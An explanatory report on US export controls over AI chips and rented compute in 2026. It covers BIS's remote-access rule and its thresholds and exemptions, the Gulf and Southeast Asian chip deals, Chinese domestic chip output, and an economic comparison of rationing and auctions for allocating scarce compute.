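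At their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, 750 H100s could do about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year. If they reach 40% of that in practice, the total is a little over 9 × 10²⁴. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese developer could come close to that level in a year, and the operator renting it the chips would not need a licence under the new control.

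Capacity is a practical measure because a seller can count chips before it ships them but can't know how many hours a customer will use next year. Speed also matters commercially, since a developer that takes a year to train a model may finish with one that is already out of date. A limit on total use would better restrict customers that train slowly on limited capacity, but operators would have to keep and report usage records, and BIS would have to decide when to reset each customer's count.

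The threshold is harder to apply when customers don't rent particular machines. Suppose a cloud company has 20,000 H100s in one pool, and its software sends each job to whichever chips are free. A Chinese customer usually uses 300 chips, but 900 in a busy hour. Its access could be counted as 300 chips (its usual use), 900 (its highest use) or 20,000 (every chip its jobs might run on). An operator can avoid this uncertainty by capping what the customer can use at once at a level below the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recommends that companies document the method they choose.

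### Customers behind the customer

The control covers compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid it. Holland & Knight explains that it applies to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in the training, or supplies models to such a company.

Training cases are fairly simple. If a software firm in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese carmaker, the Japanese data centre is providing 15.8 million TPP for the carmaker, regardless of who signed the contract.

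Supplying models is harder to measure. A French developer might rent 5,000 B200s in Norway, equivalent to 15 times the threshold, and answer requests from thousands of businesses, including a Chinese one that accounts for 1% of the requests. Counting only the chips that serve the Chinese customer makes more sense than counting all 5,000, but the same chips process many customers' requests together, so the developer would have to estimate that customer's share.

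Data centres' checks for Chinese ownership or control are meant to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to National Law Review. A customer owned by several Chinese shareholders should therefore raise questions, even if it has no Chinese parent.

### Data centres that won't name their customers

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which under the EAR includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The new rule makes it difficult for a seller to stay ignorant, because the seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers and be able to show this information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolved the doubt before shipping.

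Suppose a Taiwanese server maker is about to sell 2,000 B200s to a data centre in Finland, which plans to rent half of them to a reseller that won't identify its customers. Those 1,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of 36 million, three times the threshold, so the seller can't ignore the question of who will use them. It could ask for the reseller's customer list, or try to rely on a contract that forbids large rentals to Chinese companies and allows audits. If it gets neither, it must get a licence or drop the sale.

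In a shortage, it is easier for the seller to supply the next customer in its queue. The Finnish data centre could lose its place although nobody has shown that any Chinese company would have used its chips. A data centre may have honest reasons for withholding names, such as confidentiality clauses or a reseller's fear that the data centre will approach the customers directly. Large cloud companies that deal with their own customers will find it easier to answer than small ones that sell through brokers.

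The presumption is still hard to do without. If missing information protected sellers, every operator with a Chinese customer would have a reason to keep no records. But the seller mostly knows only what the data centre tells it. A false customer list may satisfy the seller, and BIS will then need another source to discover the lie.

### A change of use counts as a transfer

Operators can decide to serve Chinese customers after their chips arrive. BIS covers this by treating a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", the EAR's term for a change of end use or end user within a foreign country. The operator then needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved.

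Suppose a German operator bought 5,000 H100s in 2025 for European customers. In March 2027 a Chinese games company asks to rent 700 of them, and the operator can agree. In June the games company asks for 100 more, which would bring its total to 12.7 million TPP. The operator has to get a licence before it agrees. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand from another data centre and played no part in the original export.

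From 19 November 2026, anyone who ships covered chips without a licence generally has to tell the recipient that it needs BIS's permission to switch the chips to the prohibited use later. A recipient that has received this notice will struggle to claim that it didn't know. Owners of chips delivered earlier may never have received a notice, and some may be small companies that have never dealt with BIS.

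### Existing operators and the 90 days

Operators that already provided a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. The executive order that governs licensing allows departments 90 days to decide a case, so even without any delay at BIS, a decision on an application made the day the rule took effect could take the whole period.

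Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this a grandfathering period, but the period only postpones the requirement. The rule doesn't expressly define "significant volume" for these operators, although BIS seems to mean the 12-million threshold.

It is also unclear what an operator would be violating by continuing without a licence. The operator isn't exporting anything, and its use of the chips hasn't changed since the rule took effect. WilmerHale observes that BIS didn't identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. BIS says only that the operator may "face future export restrictions".

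That threat will worry some operators more than others. A company planning to fill a new building with Rubin chips can't risk losing its supply. But one that already has all the chips it expects to buy, and whose main tenant is Chinese, might keep serving that tenant until its hardware wears out, although it would still need spare parts.

### The exemption for recommender systems

Operators don't need a licence for compute they provide only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, videos or posts that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers these less dangerous than other uses. According to Katten, the seller has to report the arrangement, including the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made.

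The definition covers only systems that customers use exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial content and that can't generate new text, images, video or software. A Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 H100s in Singapore to decide which shoes to show each visitor, but it would lose the exemption if it also used them to write the shoe descriptions.

It is hard to ensure that the chips do nothing else. Recommender systems and language models both run on accelerators, and shoppers are less active at night, so the shopping company would save money by training a language model on the idle chips between midnight and six. The seller, which filed the report, would probably not notice. The operator might see a change in the pattern of use, but only if it was looking for one.

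BIS's explanation of the rule also seems to conflict with the exemption. Katten found a passage saying that data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, and it recommends that companies confirm the exemption is available before relying on it. The regulation should carry more weight than the explanation, but an operator with a large Chinese retailer as a tenant has until February to find out whether it needs a licence.

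### BIS's claim that some rentals already needed a licence

BIS also said that the 2023 rule had always covered some rentals. In its view, chips are "for" a Chinese company when that company buys them, directly or indirectly, or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's compute. It advised companies that had broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

The older control and the new one cover different arrangements. In the examples below, there is one Chinese customer, and the exporter knew of the plan when it shipped the chips.

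| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Share of the data centre | Aggregate TPP rented | New control | 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Not covered | Covered |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 1,500 | 1,000 | 67% | 15.8 million | Covered | Covered |
| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | Not covered | Not covered |

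A small data centre whose main tenant is Chinese could therefore need a licence even below 12 million TPP, and its suppliers may have been breaking the rules since 2023.

BIS can reconcile this with its old guidance, because the guidance was about providing compute as a service and the 2023 rule is about shipping chips. On a reasonable reading of "for", a company that shipped 1,000 H100s to Malaysia because a Chinese customer had arranged to use them all was arguably shipping them for that customer, even if the customer only used them remotely.

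It is harder to argue that companies should have known BIS's reading of the law. BIS had said for years that it did not regulate renting out compute, and the 2023 rule didn't mention remote users or a 50% test. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements "contestable". A supplier that reports itself may reduce any penalty, but it also accepts a reading of the law that a court might reject.

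### Can BIS license a service?

The legal dispute is over the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and it worded section 744.24 to fit that description. The regulation requires licences for exports, re-exports and transfers of chips, not for the sale of computing time. BIS has long required licences based on an item's use, for example when an exporter knows that an ordinary item will go into a missile programme.

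Lawyers who doubt BIS's authority point out that the rule applies to data centres outside the United States. An operator in Germany that already owns its chips, for example, must ask the US government for permission before renting more than a certain number of them to a particular customer. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

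Congress has described the Remote Access Security Act as a bill to extend the 2018 Act so that the government can restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of technologies, including AI chips, through cloud services. The bill has had support from both parties but hasn't become law.

BIS has its strongest legal case with new sales, because a chip is about to cross a border, the seller knows what the data centre will do with it, and the 2018 Act plainly covers the shipment. Its case is weaker when an operator starts renting chips it already owns to a Chinese company, because BIS then has to treat a new customer as a transfer. The EAR's definition of a transfer does include a change of end use, which supports that reading. The case is weakest when an existing operator has changed nothing, and BIS's vague warning about future restrictions suggests that it saw the problem.

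A court may not rule on this soon. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law for challenging government agencies, so a company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers. Companies that depend on BIS for licences also have good reason not to sue it.

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access itself, so BIS would no longer need to find a shipment or a change of use. Its authority over existing operators would also be much clearer. Depending on its final wording, the Act might also cover data centres in the United States. It would help less with BIS's claims about past rentals, since defendants could cite the new law as evidence that the old one hadn't covered them. The revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which congressional leaders agreed to put in the 2026 defence package, also has provisions on remote access, so Congress may settle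 part of the question there first.

### What the rule doesn't cover

A Chinese company can still rent below the threshold from each of several operators. If ten unconnected data centres each rent it 700 H100s, it has 7,000 chips with a combined TPP of 111 million, more than nine times the threshold, and none of the ten needs a licence under the new control. Separate sites are a poor way to train one very large model, but they work well for running finished models or testing many small ones. BIS can respond to particular cases by notifying a company that specified shipments need a licence, but it has to learn of those cases first.

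The rule also doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres in the United States, according to National Law Review, because chips installed there haven't been exported. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Malaysia unless the data centre's operator gets a licence could try to rent them in Virginia instead. But the US government can demand records from an American data centre or order it to end the rental, which is harder to do abroad.

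Hidden ownership remains a problem because the checks depend on what customers disclose. A Chinese company can get a friend in Dubai to set up a business, then lend the business money and use its account without owning any shares in it. The rule covers this arrangement because the compute is for the Chinese company, but the data centre's operator may know only that a customer from Dubai pays its bills.

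Chinese companies can also use finished models without renting chips. If an American developer runs its model in the United States, the rule doesn't cover its Chinese customers, although the developer may refuse to serve them. If it runs the model abroad, its Chinese business counts towards the threshold, but answering one company's questions usually takes far fewer chips than training a model. The Chinese company can then train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the company can download them and run the model on chips in China without an account.

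## Foreign policy: what controlling supply gains and costs

BIS's licensing decisions affect foreign governments as well as the companies that want chips. American officials want chip export policy to slow China's military and AI development, reward friendly governments, keep foreign customers on American technology, and bring in money. These aims often conflict, because a sale that earns money or pleases a partner can also give China access to computing power.

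### Where the aims collide

At the December 2026 Senate hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's transcript. The Commerce Department was less absolute when it announced the remote-access rule in November, as it also promised to promote American technology abroad for legitimate uses, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. President Trump said the same day that selling China less advanced chips was "a good thing".

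The government has also charged for access. In August 2025 the White House let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips in China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In December it asked for 25% on the more powerful H200. By May 2026 BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. If they had all shipped at an assumed price of $25,000 each, the government would have earned about $5.5 billion.

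Those chips had roughly three-quarters as much computing power as Chinese labs were renting abroad in large clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented total at the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s. So within about six months the government approved one large supply of compute for China and moved to cut off another. A defender of both decisions could argue that many of the rented chips are Blackwells, a generation newer than the H200, and that the H200 licences restricted who could use the chips. But those restrictions are hard to enforce, because Chinese buyers could redirect chips after import or hide the real user behind a shell company, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned.

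### The Gulf agreements

The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia at the equivalent of 50,000 H100s each for 2025–27. BIS dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, the week Trump visited the region to announce chip agreements with both governments. Mallesons' *Trump administration’s AI export shake-up* (2025) described the UAE as one of the first countries to gain better access by negotiating for itself. Older rules still required licences for exports to both countries, so the agreements were promises about how Washington would use its licensing power.

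The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. Its Saudi counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns. The quantities varied widely between the first announcements and the first approvals:

| Date | Announcement or approval | Quantity | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Preliminary US–UAE agreement, as reported by Reuters | 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, until at least 2027 | One-fifth for G42, the rest for American companies building in the UAE |
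| May 2025 | Nvidia's agreement with Humain | 18,000 Blackwells at first, and several hundred thousand over five years | Humain |
| November 2025 | Commerce Department approvals | Up to 35,000 Blackwells each | G42 and Humain |

If the 500,000 chips were B200s, one year's supply to the UAE would have had a TPP of 18 billion, about 23 times the Diffusion Rule's three-year cap. The UAE planned a five-gigawatt data-centre campus, according to SemiAnalysis. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that campus could run 2.5 million Blackwell chips, or five years' supply at the reported rate.

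Mondaq reported that the two governments had to accept strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. Reuters reported that for every data centre G42 built at home, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Washington had issued the first licences after the UAE made plans to invest an equal amount in America. The agreement therefore served both partner relations and revenue. It also favoured American companies, because they would own four-fifths of the chips in the UAE.

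Deliveries were far slower than the announcements suggested. G42's first approval came six months after the agreement and covered about a third of its reported share for a single year. The clearest early figure for chips already in the UAE came from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s. That is only about 6,800 H100s by TPP, and Microsoft had obtained the licences under President Biden. Shipments since then have probably raised the total, especially after July 2026, when BIS let fully pre-approved supply chains ship to the UAE without a licence.

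The case for the agreements is that the Gulf has money, land and energy, and its governments could otherwise have built with Chinese equipment. But CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that companies expand where power is cheap and incentives are generous, and that every new site abroad is another place from which chips can go missing. The agreements also add large customers to a queue of American buyers. Whether American buyers wait longer as a result depends on how many chips are actually shipped to the Gulf. The approved 70,000 wouldn't have made much difference, but 500,000 a year would have.

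### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf agreements dealt with two governments, and the American AI Exports Program, which grew out of a July 2025 executive order, extends this approach to any friendly country that wants a complete American system. Consortia of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and other agencies can help with loans, loan guarantees, investment and diplomacy.

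The program is meant to allocate computing power by alliance, but it has limited control over the chips. Suppose a consortium offers Indonesia a data centre with 5,000 B200s, American cloud software and a system for reading hospital scans. If Commerce chooses the package, a federal loan could help the buyer place its order sooner. But the order would still join Nvidia's queue, and under the requirements in place since November, the seller would need an export licence unless the data centre had an American owner. An Indonesian ministry that wants to own the data centre is therefore in a weaker position to get the chips than an American cloud company that wants to rent computing power to the ministry.

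Washington also discourages companies from using chips made by the Chinese company Huawei instead. When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend accelerators could break US law because Huawei had probably relied on unlawfully obtained American technology. The law firm O'Melveny noted that companies could face enforcement action for using them without a licence.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that earlier American controls were meant to keep critical technology from China, and that those of Trump's second term are also meant to gain control of the worldwide AI industry. The program fits this description well. The November rule fits it less well, because it limits sales to local companies in five countries where the program is meant to make American technology the standard.

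### Southeast Asia after November 2026

Southeast Asian governments attracted data centres partly by welcoming both American and Chinese companies. Malaysia benefited most. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Neither Malaysia nor the United States had a reliable count, because Malaysian law didn't require operators to name their customers.

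Malaysia began tightening its rules before BIS did. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS released its remote-access rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres would have to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. He later limited the GPU disclosure to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. The government hopes to put a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, after the American deadline for existing operators.

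These disclosures would give inspectors limited help. Electricity use can show that almost none of the thousands of chips imported for a building are running, but not which chips are inside. Tom's Hardware, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), noted that Johari hadn't said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or allow inspections. Many landlords may not know who the final users are, because they rent space to companies that bring their own servers.

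The Malaysian government is nevertheless cooperating. Second finance minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said "we will comply" (The Straits Times, *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*), and officials told operators not to serve Megaspeed or the other companies BIS had blacklisted. Malaysia has good reasons to do so. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion (around $15 billion) against China's RM38 billion, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklistings, as The Vanguard USA reported.

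Cooperation has not been smooth in either direction. Washington asked Malaysia and Singapore to police the chip trade but told them little about it. According to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, Johari complained that nobody had given Malaysia evidence of illegal re-exports and said, "We cannot simply accuse." Singapore's authorities said that American officials had given them limited help with their 2025 investigation of Megaspeed.

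Private companies went further than the rule required, and because chips were scarce, they lost little by doing so. The rule allows small rentals to Chinese companies without a licence, but companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds to drop Chinese customers altogether if they wanted more chips, according to a CNBC report relayed by Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. Dell and Supermicro told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia had stopped their server deliveries, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

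Lenders pulled back too. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* carried a Bloomberg report on four affected loans:

- $6.6 billion for Bridge Data Centres, whose customers include ByteDance
- $480 million for Aolani, a Singapore neocloud that also serves ByteDance
- $372 million for Digital Halo, which serves Alibaba in Malaysia
- $300 million for GMI Cloud, to buy chips for Tencent's use in Thailand

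Together the loans come to about $7.8 billion, though some lenders were only delaying or reviewing them. SemiAnalysis reportedly puts delayed or cancelled cloud business at $12.58 billion. It is hard to tell without the method whether that figure counts loans, rental contracts or chip orders, so it can't be added to the $7.8 billion.

The damage to Malaysia's economy looks small overall. In the bank CIMB's worst case, six months of disruption and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction would take only 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027. The costs fall mostly on particular owners and lenders. VietNamNet's *Hàng loạt dự án trung tâm dữ liệu Đông Nam Á* described half-finished sites in Johor and Thailand whose owners had reserved power and water but couldn't import servers.

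American companies may gain from this. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint suggested that they are the only customers large enough to replace the Chinese ones, and that operators may have to cut prices to attract them. Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that Trump has also talked about limiting the data centres that American companies run abroad. If he did, the region would lose its Chinese tenants and have trouble finding American ones.

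A third option for some operators may be to smuggle their chips into China. Industry officials told the Journal that small companies with only Chinese customers might find this more profitable. The Commerce Department is adding inspectors to prevent this. It had eight export-control officers worldwide in 2025 and expected 20 by the end of 2026.

### China's purchases and its own chips

China's government also limits which American chips its companies may buy, including some H200 products. This weakens a common argument for exports, that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing can limit that dependence by allowing imports only when domestic chips aren't good enough.

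How soon China could do without imports depends on how many accelerators it can make. The published estimates measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | Basis and interest |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Huawei Ascend chips in 2025 | Government assessment from the official who runs the controls |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | About 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026 | Huawei's reported plans, from unnamed sources |
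| Institute for Progress, March 2026 | Equivalent to about 250,000 H200s in 2026, from all Chinese makers | Calculated from its comparison with H200 exports; the institute favours tighter controls |

The last row comes from an Institute for Progress (2026) estimate that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, about four times China's domestic production that year after adjusting for computing power. Huawei's plan implies higher domestic production, since a 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500 and 600,000 of them would equal about 470,000 H200s. But plans for new chips often fall behind schedule, and Huawei has an obvious reason to sound confident.

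Some of this output also depends on foreign parts. SemiAnalysis found that most of Huawei's earlier Ascend 910B and 910C chips contained dies from TSMC, which Huawei had obtained through another company, and memory from Samsung. Chinese chipmakers have been drawing down a stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. Output that depends on a stockpile can rise for a year or two and then fall.

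### Does denial slow China or help its chip makers?

Jensen Huang argues that bans push China to build its own industry and lose the United States both sales and influence. He also said in 2025 that controls hadn't slowed China's progress in AI. Huang has an obvious interest, since he valued the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees and argues that selling chips would itself help China's chip industry, The Korea Times reported. Amodei also has an interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and needs the same scarce chips.

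Chinese companies started moving money to domestic suppliers soon after the November rule. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027 but might now give up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to a 2 December Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance planned similar changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, published the software it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's newest chips. It is also training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei hardware, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Nvidia's chips have been much harder to replace for training than for inference, so if V5 succeeds, other developers will have a proven alternative for training.

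Money that Tencent moves away from Nvidia will add to Chinese chip output only if factories can make more chips. Huang's argument would be strong if Chinese factories had spare capacity, but Reuters found that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can't expand fast enough, and that the new American rules make it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung. Analysts expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Tencent and Alibaba will probably compete for the same limited supply of Ascend chips, and their money will raise prices and profits before it raises output.

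But over a longer period, Huawei can spend those profits on engineers and suppliers, and programmers who have adapted their software to Ascend chips have less reason to return to Nvidia. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes China's adaptations to scarce compute as increasingly durable. Denying China chips could therefore slow it for several years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards.

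ChinaTalk estimated the slowdown by modelling the computing power available to Chinese companies in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because training the most advanced models needs large clusters. It compared when China would reach a given total with and without the remote-access rule. By the end of 2028, each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little over a month to the estimated delay. The delay would be two to three months if the rule stopped a fifth of rentals, and five or six months if it stopped half.

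Enforcement accounts for about half the spread in those results. A generous reading of the exemption for recommender systems could exclude a great deal, because one operator in Johor gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. The newsletter strongly supports the rule and calls its numbers illustrative. It estimates that rentals make up a fifth of China's compute, while its April model put the share at more than a third. The newer estimate is close to the Institute for Progress's 24%, though both figures are rough.

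Statements from affected companies support this. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. A company has little reason to tell shareholders that its products will be late, even if it might exaggerate its difficulties when lobbying against a rule.

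Delaying China's access to compute need not delay its models' capabilities by the same amount. Developers can learn from published research, copy the behaviour of American models, or find ways to train with fewer chips. A joint US–UK government assessment put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was probably China's most capable model in the summer of 2026, about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations. China got there using both rented and smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggling supplies about 22% of China's computing power, nearly as much as renting. Huang, who had long denied that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips to China, admitted it at the December hearing, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Closing the rental route will do less if more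 chips are smuggled instead.

Cutting off rentals also deprives the United States of intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries to American ones because Washington can collect information more easily at home. Gear Live, summarising Carnegie's survey, wrote that US agencies can see some of what Chinese companies are building when those companies rent American-linked compute, but lose this view when the work moves to Huawei chips in China.

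Lost sales are easier to count, and so far they have been small. In 2023, when Chinese orders worth $5 billion were reportedly cancelled, Nvidia told Fortune (2023) that the new controls would have no meaningful effect in the near term because demand elsewhere was so high. The worst direct loss came in April 2025, when the US government suddenly required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and supplier commitments it could no longer use. The loss was large because nobody else wanted the H20. An H200 or a Blackwell refused to a Chinese buyer can be sold to another customer, and in November 2026 sellers were already looking for new buyers for GPUs meant for Chinese tenants.

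The whole $50 billion Chinese market would be only about 12% of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at the October 2026 rate. Huang has suggested that it could reach $200 billion by 2030, according to TeckNexus. Losing a market of that size would hurt Nvidia far more, particularly if the shortage had ended by then. The reported rush for the RTX Pro 5500, which needs no licence, suggests that Chinese buyers still want American chips, although Huang told reporters in December 2025 that China wouldn't accept chips made weaker for its market.

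### What access is worth when the rules keep changing

A government that offers access to chips wants something in return, such as investment, tighter customs checks or a promise not to buy from Huawei. The other government will give more if it expects the access to last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington changed the terms eight times:

| Date | Change | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
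| January 2025 | BIS published the Diffusion Rule | Caps for most countries, including Malaysia, the UAE and Saudi Arabia |
| April 2025 | The government required licences for the H20 | Chinese buyers lost a chip designed for them |
| May 2025 | BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule, and Trump announced the Gulf agreements | The caps disappeared, and two governments received large promises |
| August 2025 | The White House agreed to sales in return for 15% of revenue | Some sales to China could resume |
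| December 2025 to January 2026 | Trump and then BIS opened the way for H200 sales | Chinese buyers could apply for a much stronger chip |
| Mid-2026 | BIS confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences | It closed an opening that had lasted about a year |
| July 2026 | BIS changed the rules for the UAE | Approved supply chains no longer needed a licence for each sale |
| November 2026 | BIS introduced the remote-access rule and licences for five countries | Local companies in Malaysia and elsewhere lost free access |

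That is roughly one change every three months, while a data centre can take two or three years to plan and build. A Malaysian company that started work in the summer of 2025 had no cap and needed no licence. Before it was likely to have finished building, it needed a licence for new chips and, if it had a large Chinese tenant, another to keep serving that tenant.

Even a small risk that Washington will withdraw a favour adds up over a few years. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance of withdrawal each quarter. That implies a chance of 0.9¹², or about 28%, that the favour survives 12 quarters. A lender that needs three years to recover its money would give the favour little weight, and so would a government asked to make lasting concessions in exchange. S&P's analysts made a similar point about Southeast Asia in November, writing that lenders and operators would probably stay more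 cautious even if BIS reversed the rule the next day.

The UAE has done better than Malaysia. Its access depends on agreements with named companies, matched by Emirati investment in the United States that Washington would lose if the arrangement collapsed. Malaysia could import chips freely because no rule prevented it, so BIS could end that access without breaking a promise. A new president or a change in the law could still undo a negotiated arrangement, and poorer countries can't offer hundreds of billions of dollars in investment to secure one.

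Frequent rule changes give Washington some leverage, because a government that fears losing its access has a reason to cooperate quickly, as Malaysia did. But they also make it harder for that government to know which rules it is cooperating with. BIS may still revise its November rule, and Congress may change the law on remote access. By the time Malaysia's parliament takes up its data-centre bill in 2027, the American rules that prompted much of the bill may have changed.

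## Licences and priorities compared with prices

A rule change in November 2026 ended Malaysian data-centre companies' unrestricted access to American chips, regardless of how much they were willing to pay. Washington could instead have let every buyer bid, charged extra where a sale created a security risk, and subsidised buyers whose work benefits the public. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when rationing works better than prices, and their answers depend mostly on what officials can learn from a high bid.

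### Three buyers and 100 units

Suppose a seller has 100 units of compute, each a few hours' use of an accelerator, and three buyers want 180 between them.

| Buyer | Units wanted | Worth to the buyer, per unit | Effect on other people, per unit | Net worth per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 80 | $10 | None | $10 |
| Public researcher B | 40 | $6 | $8 benefit | $14 |
| Foreign cloud C | 60 | $12 | $5 security cost | $7 |

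B publishes its results, so other people gain from them. C's $5 is the average harm from the chance that one of its customers works for a hostile army.

In an auction, C outbids the others and takes 60 units, A takes the remaining 40, and B gets nothing. The price settles at $10 a unit because A wants more units and would pay that much for each. The buyers get $1,120 of value, but C's purchases cost other people $300, leaving a net value of $820.

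| Scheme | A | B | C | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 40 | 0 | 60 | $820 |
| B served first, then an auction | 0 | 40 | 60 | $980 |
| C barred, A served first | 80 | 20 | 0 | $1,080 |
| Charge of $5 on C, subsidy of $8 to B, then an auction | 60 | 40 | 0 | $1,160 |
| C barred, B served first | 60 | 40 | 0 | $1,160 |

The charge and subsidy make the bids equal the true values. C will now offer at most $7 and B up to $14, so the auction gives B all it wants and A the rest. No other division of the 100 units does better. But the ban and priority in the last row do equally well without an auction, so officials who know how the buyers rank can use them to match the best pricing scheme.

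Priority is worth nothing to B at the auction price of $10, because a unit is worth only $6 to B. B needs a low price as well as an early place in the queue, and a priority rating under the Defense Production Act gives it only the place. The subsidy costs $320, which has to come from another source because C stops buying and the charge on C raises nothing.

The seller might instead fix its price at $6, which all three buyers can pay, and fill orders as they arrive. The six possible arrival sequences give between $820 and $1,160, and average about $993. In this example, a queue in random order does better on average than the auction, because the auction ranks the three buyers in exactly the wrong order.

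### When a high bid misleads

Condorelli (2013), in *Market and non-market mechanisms for the optimal allocation of scarce resources*, models an allocator that wants to serve people with a particular quality, such as patients who will benefit most from a treatment, but can see only public facts about them and what they are willing to pay. If the people it wants to serve also tend to bid more, it should sell to the highest bidders, even if it cares nothing about revenue.

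If higher bidders tend to have lower net values, the allocator would like to favour low bidders, but it can't because everyone would then bid low. Condorelli proves that the allocator does best by ignoring the bids and ranking people by what it can observe, or by holding a lottery if they all look alike. The three buyers fit this case because their net values fall from $14 to $10 to $7 as their bids rise from $6 to $10 to $12. A lottery yields $993 on average, and a list that puts B first and C last yields $1,160.

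Bids may also be informative only up to some level, above which they mostly reflect who has the most money. Condorelli's solution is an auction with a maximum bid and a lottery among those who reach it. He says this is practically the same as selling below the market price and rationing the excess demand at random. Nvidia also sells below the market price, but it uses a queue instead of a lottery. Condorelli's result would justify Nvidia's pricing only if the very highest bidders are worse customers to serve than those just below them.

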